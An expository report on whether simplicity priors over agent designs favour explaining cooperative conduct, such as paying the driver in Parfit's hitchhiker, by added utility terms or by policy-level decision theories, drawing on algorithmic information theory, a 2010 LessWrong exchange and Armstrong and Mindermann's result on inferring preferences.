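# Simplicity priors over agent designs: do they favour added values or different decision theories?

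## What is the difference between an agent's values and its way of deciding?

A simplicity prior over agent designs assigns a probability to each account of how an agent works before any evidence comes in. It gives more weight to accounts with shorter descriptions, and in its standard form each extra bit of description halves the weight. Two quite different accounts can fit the same conduct. For example, a woman who repays a debt that nobody can enforce may care about the lender or about keeping her word. Or she may care only about her own benefit and decide by a rule under which repaying comes out best. The question is whether a preference for short descriptions favours either account.

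Silas Barta (2010) argued in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that simplicity favours the selfish account. A commenter called Perplexed preferred to attribute the difference to people's values. Their exchange uses concepts from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes.

### Utility functions and decision rules

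A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent values them for their own sake. Each of its components, such as a weight on a child's welfare, is a utility term. A shopkeeper who is polite only to keep his customers needs no term for their happiness, because he doesn't value it for its own sake. A decision theory, or decision rule, is the procedure that turns the agent's values and beliefs into a choice. The philosophy paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes the same distinction when it describes agents as a decision algorithm combined with credences (degrees of belief) and utilities.

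Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the main decision theories into one formula. For each act *a* the agent computes

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*),

which is the utility U of every possible outcome *o*, weighted by the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical case where she does *a*. She then picks the act with the highest sum. The theories share U and differ over how to work out "if *a*". Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, for whom decision theories do not compete over value but are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

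Under causal decision theory, the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. She imagines changing her act and its effects while holding the rest of the world fixed. Under evidential decision theory, she chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her choosing it. She treats the act as news and asks how good that news would be, given everything she has already observed.

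This report uses "policy-level decision theory" for a family of rules under which an agent chooses as the best overall policy or algorithm would prescribe, even after she has received the benefit of having that policy. One such rule is functional decision theory. When an agent following it imagines a different output from her decision function, she also imagines changes in everything that depends on that output, including a copy's choice or the forecast of someone who has modelled her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, though neither affects the other. Another such rule, updateless decision theory, ranks whole policies, which are plans that assign an action to every possible observation.

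Evidential and functional reasoners are easy to confuse because both take account of things their acts do not cause. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* distinguishes them by which correlations they consider. An evidential reasoner considers every correlation, while a functional reasoner considers causal effects and only those other correlations that would change if her algorithm had a different output. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. On the standard treatment, an evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, as a causal reasoner does, because the lesion does not depend on her reasoning.

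### Parfit's hitchhiker

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises a passing stranger a large reward for driving him home, but he cannot pay until they arrive. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away any lie. He is also what Parfit calls never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would make him worse off, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can see this and leaves him there for the night, so he would have been better off being trustworthy.

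Parfit thinks the man cannot simply decide, while still in the desert, to keep his promise, because a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

Later writers raised the stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying, the fare is $1,000, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. The case tests a decision theory after the rescue, when the traveller is standing beside a cash machine in the city.

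A causal reasoner refuses. Paying costs him $1,000, and nothing he does now can put him back in the desert.

An evidential reasoner also refuses to pay. Yudkowsky explains in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that the traveller can already see he is in the city, so paying gives him no further evidence that he was rescued. Given what he has observed, the probability of rescue is 1 whether or not he pays, and the only difference between the two acts is the $1,000 he loses by paying. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a parallel puzzle in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, where a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a transparent box only if she expects the agent to leave a smaller sum behind on seeing the full box. He notes that evidential decision theory favours taking both sums.

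A policy-level reasoner pays. He compares two ways of being, and the sight of the city does not alter the comparison. If the driver reads travellers correctly 99 times in 100, whether or not they mean to pay, the sums are these:

- With a policy of paying, he dies with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses the fare. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990.
- With a policy of refusing, he dies with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is $990,000.

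An updateless agent, as Yudkowsky describes it, works out that the best policy is to pay when it observes that it is already in the city, and it does not recalculate when it arrives. The agent survives because the driver can see from its face that it is honest.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares set the game between an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason the same way.

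A causal reasoner defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, and defecting earns her $1,000 more than cooperating whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. An evidential reasoner cooperates because her cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. A functional reasoner also cooperates. She regards both choices as the output of one procedure, and she prefers the outcome where that output is "cooperate".

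The twin need not be perfect. Let the correlation κ (kappa) be the probability that the other player acts as she does because the two are alike. In the remaining cases his choice has nothing to do with hers, and he cooperates with some probability *q*. For an evidential or a policy-level reasoner, cooperating is then worth

κ × $1,000,000 + (1 − κ) × *q* × $1,000,000,

and defecting is worth

$1,000 + (1 − κ) × *q* × $1,000,000.

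The terms in *q* cancel, and cooperation is better whenever κ is above 1 in 1,000. The value of κ makes no difference to a causal reasoner, since she counts only what her act causes.

An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates with her copy but, as the hitchhiker, doesn't pay the driver. She doesn't know her copy's choice when she makes her own, so her choice can be evidence about it. When she decides whether to pay, she has already seen what the driver decided, so paying gives her no new evidence about it. If a hitchhiker does pay, the decision rule alone can explain it only if that rule evaluates whole policies rather than single acts.

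### Two explanations of one payment

Suppose an observer watches a traveller reach the city, walk to the cash machine and pay the driver. On the added-value explanation, the traveller decides in the ordinary causal way but has an extra utility term. The term might be a weight on the driver's gain. Since the driver gains only what the traveller loses, the traveller would pay only if he valued the driver's money more than his own. Or the term might be for keeping promises, in which case he would pay if breaking his word troubled him more than losing $1,000. With either term, he can foresee in the desert that he will pay and honestly say so.

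On the restricted-rule explanation, the traveller values only his own benefit, but he uses only decision theories that survive selection. In the desert, the driver does the selecting, because most travellers whose decision theory would lead them to refuse to pay never reach the city.

Decision theorists usually exclude added values by stipulation, because they want to compare decision rules. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Yudkowsky and Soares let the dollar amounts stand for the agent's subjective utility, so the amounts already include anything she feels for her twin. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that a reader might pay out of honesty, then asks whether an ideally selfish agent would also survive. An observer trying to explain an agent's actual behaviour can't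 stipulate its values in this way.

Parfit describes a similar pair of options. A self-interested man who would gain from being trustworthy may be able to change his motives without changing his beliefs about rationality. If he cannot bring himself to do what he thinks is irrational, he would have to adopt a revised theory of rationality, on which it is irrational to act against one's own interest except when keeping a promise. Parfit denies that this belief would be true just because it was useful. According to the self-interest theory as he describes it, the trustworthy man acts irrationally when he pays what he promised, though it was rational for him to become someone who pays.

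Policy-level reasoners reject that verdict, and academic philosophers have been slow to accept their view. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, thinks their account is wrong, as he explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*. This dispute is about how one ought to decide, but a restricted-rule explanation requires only that some agents do reason at the policy level.

### The 2010 exchange

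Barta altered the hitchhiker case in three respects. His rescuer is Omega, an imaginary being that predicts conduct perfectly, and the fare is one cent. There is also no conversation and so no promise. Omega rescues the traveller only if it predicts that he will pay after he recovers. Barta calls any situation that lets through only minds of this sort a "Parfitian filter", and he offers two theories of the survivor who pays:

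- Theory 1a: the survivor's utility function places positive weight on benefits to himself and to Omega, and he values Omega's receiving the cent more than keeping it.
- Theory 1b: his utility function places weight only on benefits to himself, but he can use only decision theories capable of surviving the filter.

He then applies the scheme to parents, with natural selection taking Omega's place. Genes that make parents neglect their young do not reach later generations, just as travellers who would not pay do not reach the city.

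- Theory 2a: parents place positive weight on both themselves and their children.
- Theory 2b: parents place positive weight only on themselves, but they can implement only decision theories capable of surviving natural selection.

Barta claims that the actions parents take out of love are the ones a self-interested being with a suitable decision theory would take. He adds that he means no insult to parents and does not deny that they feel love.

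Barta says that the theories in each pair are observationally equivalent, and that theory 1a is worse because it makes "strictly more assumptions". In particular, it requires the survivor to value Omega for its own sake. Theory 1b restricts decision theories, but Barta argues in a footnote that this is not a further assumption, because it follows from the agent having come through the filter, which both theories must assume.

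Perplexed wanted to leave decision theory unchanged. On this view, natural selection gave people a rational or nearly rational way of deciding and then fine-tuned their utility functions. It also made people poor liars and averse to breaking promises. The hitchhiker's story can then be explained without an omniscient being. The hitchhiker promises to pay, and the driver judges from his body language that he is probably sincere. In town he pays because breaking the promise would be worse for him than losing the money. Perplexed attributes this to an "honor" module in the mind, a disutility for breaking promises, and finds standard decision theory adequate for the rest, writing, "All of morality is there in the utility function." Parents likewise have their children's welfare in their utility functions. And if people hesitate to inform on an accomplice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook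 payoffs have left out a penalty that they feel.

Barta replied that choices do not reveal a unique utility function. A man who pays Omega may like Omega, or he may regard paying as a way to benefit himself. Barta argued that adding a new value to explain each puzzling act makes the account increasingly ad hoc, and that in his version of the case it would have to include a wish to keep a promise that nobody had received. Perplexed dismissed that version as unrealistic. With real drivers, one could compare what people pay after a promise with what they pay without one, to tell whether they pay out of honour or affection.

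Each thought the other's theory was more cluttered. When another commenter suggested that promises work as constraints on action, Perplexed objected to having two kinds of entity, utilities and constraints, where one would do. Most people will break a promise if the stakes are high enough, and Perplexed took this as a sign that breaking a promise has a finite disutility.

Later in the thread, Perplexed invoked Occam's razor, the maxim that one should assume no more than necessary, against Barta's non-causal links between choices and benefits. Barta pointed out that neither theory of parental care mentions such links. Theory 2b differs from 2a only by the restriction to decision theories that survive natural selection, which everybody has to assume anyway. Perplexed conceded, "I accept your argument that Occam is neutral between you and I".

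Barta replied that he had meant a stronger claim. He said that Occam's razor is neutral about including the restriction but "not neutral on the supposition of additional terms in the utility function", and theory 2a has such a term.

Perplexed had meanwhile objected that one can at least try to measure a parent's concern for a child from the parent's choices, whereas a purely selfish utility function behind the same choices would be hard to measure even in principle. Perplexed also asked which decision theory evolution had installed. Barta named a class of theories, those that count non-causal benefits equally with causal ones. Perplexed concluded that they were talking past each other.

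Barta's standard of simplicity was minimum message length, a formal version of Occam's razor that compares explanations by the length of the message needed to state them. However, he argued by counting assumptions and did not give any message lengths.

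## How is a simplicity prior over agents defined?

Comparing explanations by length requires choosing a language to write them in. This reference language can be any programming language that can express every possible program. The definitions come from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in individual objects.

### Description length

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines it for a string of symbols *x* as

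K(*x*) = min {length of *p* : *L*(*p*) = *x*},

where *L*(*p*) = *x* means that the program *p*, run in the reference language *L*, outputs *x*. A string that repeats "01" 32 times has a short program. Most strings of the same length have no program much shorter than one that copies them out symbol by symbol. An agent's design is not a string, but one can encode it as one, for instance as source code.

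The simplicity prior gives *x* the weight 2^(−K(*x*)), so a design of 100 bits gets eight times the weight of a design of 103 bits. Each extra bit halves the weight because the chance of producing a particular program of *n* bits by tossing a fair coin for each bit is 2^(−*n*). The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the opening part of another, and Hutter's definition uses machines that meet this condition.

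No algorithm can compute K. A search may find shorter programs for *x*, but it cannot in general prove that no shorter one exists. Writing a program for an agent therefore gives only an upper bound on the agent's description length.

### Solomonoff's sum over programs

Many different programs output the same string. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave a string credit for all of them:

m(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), summed over every program *p* with *L*(*p*) = *x*.

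Solomonoff's sum is the probability that a machine fed with coin tosses outputs *x*. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) traces the sum to Occam's razor and to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the data. The sum keeps all these hypotheses and gives the shorter ones more weight. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff was looking for a prior for inductive reasoning, and Kolmogorov complexity was a side product.

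The sum and the shortest program give a single string nearly the same weight. Leonid Levin proved that −log₂ m(*x*) equals K(*x*) to within a constant, so the longer programs together raise the weight of *x* by at most a constant factor.

When an explanation covers a family of designs, its simplicity relative to another can depend on whether we compare the shortest design in each family or the families' total weights. The added-value explanation is such a family, since many different utility terms would make the traveller pay his driver. Suppose that eight of these terms each give a design of 103 bits, while a single selfish design with another decision rule takes 100 bits. The selfish explanation is simpler if we compare the shortest designs. But the eight others have a combined weight of 8 × 2^(−103) = 2^(−100), the same as the selfish design's, so the two explanations are equally simple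 if we compare totals.

A related sum, over all programs whose output begins with the symbols seen so far, is used for prediction. The weights of the possible continuations give the probability of each next symbol. Solomonoff showed that the total expected squared error of these predictions over an endless sequence of bits stays below K(*μ*) × (ln 2)/2, where *μ* is the process that generates the sequence. If K(*μ*) is 300 bits, the total is at most about 104.

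### The invariance theorem

These lengths depend on the choice of reference language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two reference languages, there is a constant *c* such that the description lengths of every string in the two languages differ by at most *c*. To prove this, one can write an interpreter for the second language in the first. That interpreter followed by the shortest program for *x* in the second language is a program for *x* in the first. So K(*x*) in the first language exceeds K(*x*) in the second by no more than the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on *x*. The same argument works with the languages swapped.

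An invariance constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can decide a comparison between two explanations of the same conduct, whose lengths may differ by only a handful of bits. Suppose that in one language an added-value explanation takes 300 bits and a restricted-rule explanation takes 304. The prior odds are then 2⁴, or 16 to 1, in favour of added values. Suppose a second language has a built-in command for choosing whole policies, which shortens the restricted-rule explanation by 10 bits and leaves the other unchanged. The lengths are then 300 and 294, and the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of the restricted rule, a shift by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the second language also lengthened the added-value explanation by 10 bits, the odds would shift by a factor of about a million. Both shifts are consistent with an invariance constant of 10 bits.

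Evidence can overcome such a bias when the explanations make different predictions. If one explanation predicts each of thirty choices with certainty and the other gives each a probability of one half, observing those choices multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 2³⁰. But if Barta's two explanations are observationally equivalent, as he claimed, every observation is equally probable under both, so evidence cannot change the odds set by the choice of language.

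Mathematicians have looked for a natural choice of language. Markus Müller considered a process in which universal machines simulate one another, with probabilities that depend on the length of the compiler each needs, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to accept only languages that have a short compiler on some agreed reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone must still choose the reference machine.

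### Two-part codes

Minimum message length, the standard Barta appealed to, splits the description of some data into two parts. As Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Introduction to minimum message length inference*, explain, the first part states a hypothesis and the second encodes the data in a code that would be efficient if the hypothesis were true. The total is

message length = −log₂ P(hypothesis) − log₂ P(data given hypothesis).

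The hypothesis with the shortest total is also the most probable given the data. A more elaborate hypothesis lengthens the first part, so it is worth using only if it shortens the second part by more.

Wallace and Georgeff (1983), in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, compared message lengths for points scattered over a square, some of which might lie along straight lines. For one set of points, listing the coordinates took 317.7 bits. Describing one line and then placing the points relative to it took 294.9 bits, and using two lines took 298.7. The second line improved the fit, but describing it took more bits than the better fit saved. The 3.8-bit difference amounts to odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of one line. For another set of points, two lines took 309.0 bits and one line took 320.8, which was longer than listing the coordinates.

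Numbers inside a hypothesis also take bits to state, so the shortest message includes only as much precision as the data warrant. Makalic and Schmidt consider codes for reporting the number of successes in ten trials with an unknown chance of success. The best code allows only four estimates of that chance (0, 0.25, 0.70 and 1) and needs 3.65 bits on average. A code with the single estimate 0.5 needs 5.01 bits, and a code with a separate estimate for each of the eleven possible results is also longer than the best one. A weight on another person's welfare is also a number inside a hypothesis. One payment of $1,000 shows only that the weight was large enough, so a message about that payment doesn't need to give the weight to three decimal places.

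Two-part messages are closely related to Kolmogorov complexity. In Dowe (2010), the first part of the message is a program that makes a universal machine behave as the hypothesis predicts, and the second part makes it write out the data. But in practice, people who use minimum message length design a special language for each problem. Wallace and Georgeff acknowledge that choosing a language for hypotheses means choosing a prior over them.

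Barta's two theories of the man who pays Omega predict the payment equally well, so the second parts of their messages have the same length. Only the first parts differ, and their lengths depend on what counts as a hypothesis about an agent.

### Policies, goals and pairs

A prior over agents can be defined over policies, such as one that includes paying the driver on arrival in the city. Some programs that implement this policy contain a term for keeping promises, while others contain a selfish utility function and a decision rule that chooses between policies. Solomonoff's sum adds the weights of all these programs. Because a policy doesn't specify values or a decision rule, a prior over policies assigns no probability to either explanation of the payment.

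Alternatively, one can hold the decision rule fixed and let the prior range over goals. If the rule is causal decision theory, a traveller who pays must have wanted something that paying brought about, such as a kept promise, so the added-value explanation is favoured. Perplexed argued this way. One could instead fix a selfish utility function and vary the rule, which would favour the restricted-rule explanation. In either case, the result comes from what was held fixed, not from simplicity.

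The question of neutrality arises only when the prior ranges over pairs of a decision rule and a utility function. Let C be the causal rule, P a policy-level rule, S a selfish utility function and S+T the same function with an extra term. If the pairs (C, S+T) and (P, S) lead to the same conduct, the prior odds of the first against the second are

2^(K(P, S) − K(C, S+T)).

The prior is neutral between these two pairs if the exponent is zero. Adding the separate lengths of the rule and the utility function can overstate the length of a pair. Hutter lists the result that a pair's length equals, to within a constant, the length of its first member plus the extra bits needed to specify the second given the shortest program for the first. For example, if a rule already contains a model of other people, a utility term for their welfare can refer to that model instead of building its own.

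Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a prior over pairs that favours short descriptions is not enough to recover an agent's actual pair from its behaviour. A prior can also range over whole universes that contain the agent, and the program for such a universe need not mention values or rules.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg worked out a prior over goals in detail in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They wanted to know when a system is better described as an agent with a goal than as a device that reacts mechanically to its inputs. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between physical and intentional explanations. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

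Their method gives each kind of description half of the prior probability and proceeds as follows:

- A device is a function from past inputs and outputs to a probability for each next output. In the idealised version, a device whose description takes *n* bits gets the weight 2^(−*n*).
- An agent has a goal, expressed as a utility function, and follows a fixed rule. It takes an act that is best for the goal with probability 1 − ε and some other act with probability ε. The observer averages over all values of ε, which allows for clumsy agents.
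- The observer works out how probable the observed conduct is under the whole mixture of devices and under the whole mixture of goals. The probability that the system is an agent is the second figure divided by the sum of the two.
- Within the mixture of goals, the same use of Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There were four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal prior weight. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gave 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic devices.

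When the triangle ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device description was much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more probable by odds of about 940 to 1, or roughly ten bits. A ten-bit bonus for devices would have cancelled that result. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the fastest route took 36.

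In one trial, whether the triangle was better described as an agent or a device depended on the hypotheses allowed. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If an agent was assumed to keep a single goal, this path was so improbable that a device explained it better. Once Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals occasionally, an agent explained the same path far better.

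Their agents all follow the same nearly optimal rule, so the method can explain surprising conduct by a different goal, by clumsiness or by a mechanical reaction, but not by a different decision theory. The model also cannot represent the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because its environments respond to acts already taken, whereas the driver responds to the policy he reads in the traveller's face. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) likewise scores a system by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. Neither method includes different decision theories, so neither tests whether simplicity favours added values over them.

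The online post *Goals and short descriptions* notes that for any policy, there is a goal that rewards exactly the acts the policy prescribes. Such a goal fits the policy perfectly but doesn't explain it, because the goal takes about as many bits to state as the policy. One remedy is to count a goal as an explanation only if every policy that serves it equally well takes many more bits to describe than the goal and the agent's beliefs together.

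That test is hard to pass if simplicity is measured by description length alone, because "the best policy for this goal, given these beliefs" is a short description of a policy. If a program can carry out that instruction, the policy's shortest description is at most a constant longer than that of the goal and the beliefs. Carrying out the instruction may take an enormous amount of computation, but K measures only description length.

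### Charging for running time

Levin proposed a measure that does take account of it:

Kt(*x*) = min {length of *p* + log₂(running time of *p*) : *L*(*p*) = *x*}.

Under Kt, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to a program's score, as does each extra bit of program length. A program of 100 bits that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps scores 140. A program of 120 bits that gives the same output in 2¹⁰ steps scores 130, so it is simpler on this measure although it is 20 bits longer. Kt is also computable, because a program can be ruled out once it has run for long enough. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is related to Kt roughly as Solomonoff's sum is related to K.

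Decision rules differ in how much computation they require, so a penalty on computation time can reverse the ranking of two explanations. It also requires choosing whose computation to count, a problem Orseau and colleagues ran into. With a Solomonoff prior over devices, the mixture of devices includes an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of that interpreter. The speed prior weakens this guarantee because it penalises devices for their computation.

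But their agents get the best plan for each goal without any penalty for the computation needed to find it. If any device can also be represented as an agent, everything may then look like one. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of *n* bits the weight 2^(−2*n*) instead of 2^(−*n*). The observer chooses the size of that correction. Someone comparing decision rules would similarly have to choose whether to penalise each rule for the deliberation it requires.

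### When an agent acts on a universal prior

Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised. AIXI has a universal prior over computable environments and takes the act with the highest expected future reward. They proved that the invariance theorem, which protects a predictor from a badly chosen reference language, does not protect AIXI.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". It starts with any computable policy and an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. It then uses a reference language in which this environment has a very short program. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold ε of 0.01, the agent assigns about 99% probability to the punishing environment and about 1% to the ordinary mixture of environments. Deviating is then worth at most 1% of the maximum reward,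 so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

Experience never corrects this belief, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions as long as the agent follows the policy. The agent could tell them apart only by deviating, and it has no reason to risk that. If the policy guesses every third bit of a sequence correctly and the others incorrectly, AIXI does the same and scores worse than random guessing.

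The language that causes this failure looks harmless by the standard of the invariance theorem, because ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits in it when ε = 0.01.

More exploration helps. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent that eventually does well on average whatever the reference language, but it must take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) described the problem in the same way and also recommended more exploration.

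An observer who only watches an agent is in a better position than AIXI, because what he sees does not depend on his beliefs. If he predicts the agent's behaviour with a Solomonoff mixture over devices, his total loss in bits exceeds that of the true description by at most the length of that description. Switching to another reference language changes this bound by a constant. Leike and Hutter's theorem therefore gives no reason to distrust his predictions in the long run.

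The observer may still not learn which pair of rule and utility function produces the conduct. If two pairs predict the same acts in every case he sees, their relative odds stay fixed because nothing he sees favours either one. AIXI keeps its fear of deviating for the same reason. The odds can change only in a case where the two pairs predict different acts, such as a rescue without a promise. An observer who can set up such cases may be able to correct a bad choice of language. But if the tests are hard to run, and he runs only those that his prior makes worthwhile, he has AIXI's problem too, because his prior can keep him from running the tests that would correct it.

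## Can any behaviour be moved from the decision rule into the utility function, and back?

Perplexed explained the hitchhiker's payment by adding a term to the hitchhiker's utility function and leaving the decision rule unchanged. The same method works for any behaviour that a computer program can produce, because one can always write a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. A similar method turns any value into part of the decision rule.

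### The wrapper construction

Let π be a policy that some program can compute and that prescribes one act in every situation. Define a utility function on histories, where a history *h* lists everything the agent observes and does:

U_π(*h*) = 1 if every act in *h* is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent who maximises U_π follows π under any of the usual decision rules. Her own acts are part of the history, so a causal reasoner can cause a score of 1 by acting as π prescribes. An evidential reasoner finds that her expected score conditional on those acts is the highest possible, and a policy-level reasoner finds that no policy scores higher than π.

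A program for U_π consists of the shortest program for π and some fixed code, the "wrapper". The wrapper goes through the history, runs π at each step, compares the result with what the agent did and prints 1 or 0. Its text is the same for every policy. Adding the causal rule C to make a complete agent takes another fixed number of bits, so

K(C, U_π) ≤ K(π) + *c*,

where *c* does not depend on π. If *c* is 60 bits, a policy of 400 bits becomes a causal reasoner with a utility function in at most 460 bits, and a policy of 4,000 bits does so in at most 4,060.

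In this version, every continuation scores 0 after one departure from π, so the agent has no reason to return to π. Scoring each act separately fixes this small defect with about the same complexity.

Suppose π is the policy of a selfish policy-level reasoner, who pays the driver on reaching the city. A causal reasoner with the utility function U_π also pays, but he values only doing what π prescribes, not the driver's welfare, keeping promises or even his own money. The program for U_π has to run π to compute what π prescribes. If the shortest program for π applies a policy-level rule to a selfish utility function, U_π still contains both the rule and that utility function.

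Behaviour can also be moved from the utility function into the decision rule. Consider a causal reasoner whose utility function is S+T, where S is selfish and T is a term for keeping promises. We can define a new rule that adds T to any utility function and applies causal decision theory to the sum. An agent with this rule and the utility function S makes the same payment as the causal reasoner. Parfit's revised theory of rationality, which makes an exception for promises, is close to such a rule. A cruder rule is to ignore the utility function and do what π prescribes.

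If any function can serve as a utility function and any procedure as a decision rule, then for every policy, the shortest explanation with a causal decision rule and the shortest explanation with a selfish utility function differ in length by at most a fixed constant.

### Does the wrapper explain anything?

The wrapper came up in the comments on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*. One commenter denied that people maximise anything and said they mostly try to keep perceptions, such as their own feelings, within tolerable limits. Another, timtyler, replied that a utility function can represent any agent whose behaviour a computer can reproduce. The wrapper takes any available model of the agent, assigns utility 1 to the act the model selects and 0 to all others, then picks the act with the highest utility. He claimed that the result is not significantly longer than the shortest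 possible model of the agent's actions.

His opponent objected that such a utility function "isn't actually compressing anything", and compared the argument for it to praising a new file format because it needs only a few bytes more than an existing one to store the same information. Other LessWrong users complained that the wrapped model chooses an act first and labels it afterwards, so the utilities play no part in the choice. For timtyler, a common format was useful because it lets one compare different kinds of agent and apply general theorems to all of them.

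timtyler was right about length, since the wrapper adds only a constant. His opponent was also right that it never saves more than a constant, because anyone who has U_π can recover π by finding the acts that keep the score at 1. A real utility term for keeping promises might take a few dozen bits and account for thousands of choices about loans, appointments and taxi fares. It also leads us to expect that the same person will return a borrowed book. U_π, by contrast, is as long as the list of rules it was built from, and an observer who has seen only some of the agent's choices cannot use it to predict the rest.

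If wrappers count as utility functions, Perplexed's claim that all of morality is in the utility function is impossible to refute. The claim has substance only if the utility function's terms have to be few and short.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turned this kind of construction into a general result. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what a person wants from her behaviour. Most methods assume that she acts optimally apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both what she wants and how she chooses her actions.

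In this model, a person moves between states by choosing acts. A reward function R serves as the utility function, giving each act in each state a number between −1 and 1. A policy assigns one act to each state. A planner *p* is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The pair (*p*, R) is compatible with the policy π if *p*(R) = π.

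Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy in advance, so that further watching could teach him nothing. Their first theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(R) = π.
- For every planner *p* and every policy π that *p* can return, there is a reward function R such that *p*(R) = π.

They call the proof trivial. The first part holds because one possible planner returns π for every reward function. The second part restates what it means for a planner to be able to return π.

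The first part is a "no free lunch" result, meaning that without further assumptions no method of inference is better than any other. Every reward function is compatible with everything the person does or would do. Watching her in more environments cannot remove this ambiguity, which matters more than the familiar one that doubling all the rewards leaves the best acts unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by regret, which is the value of the best policy for a reward function minus the value of the policy followed. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. A helper who knows only the person's policy cannot rule out that the person has this reward function.

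### The degenerate pairs

A simplicity prior is the usual remedy for a no-free-lunch result. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here because some absurd planner-reward pairs are among the simplest. They describe three "degenerate" pairs, all compatible with any given policy π. One uses a greedy planner and another uses its reverse, and both planners consider only the immediate reward for each act.

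| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns π whatever the rewards | 0 for every act |
| Greedy | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the act π prescribes, 0 for any other |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the act π prescribes, 0 for any other |

In the indifferent pair, all the behaviour is in the planner, and the agent values nothing. The traveller pays the driver because his planner returns that action, and he would pay even if he hated paying. In the greedy pair, all the behaviour is in the reward function, as with the wrapper. The traveller pays because he values paying, and his planner only compares immediate rewards. In the anti-greedy pair, the traveller dislikes paying more than anything else he could do, and his planner always picks the action he dislikes most.

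To show that these pairs are simple, Armstrong and Mindermann start from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π. From π one can build either the planner that ignores rewards, which is then paired with a zero reward function, or the reward function that scores obedience to π, which is then paired with a greedy planner. Both additions are short, since a zero reward function takes almost no code and a greedy planner needs little more than a loop that remembers the best act so far.

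They call a reference language *c*-reasonable if none of these conversions, applied to any pair, adds more than *c* bits. They show that in such a language each of the three degenerate pairs is at most *c* bits longer than the simplest pair compatible with π, which follows almost immediately from the definition. The more substantive claim, which they argue for but do not prove, is that ordinary programming languages meet the definition with a small *c*. They acknowledge that the result fails in some languages, such as one that encodes the intuitively correct pair as the single symbol "0" and makes all the others extremely long.

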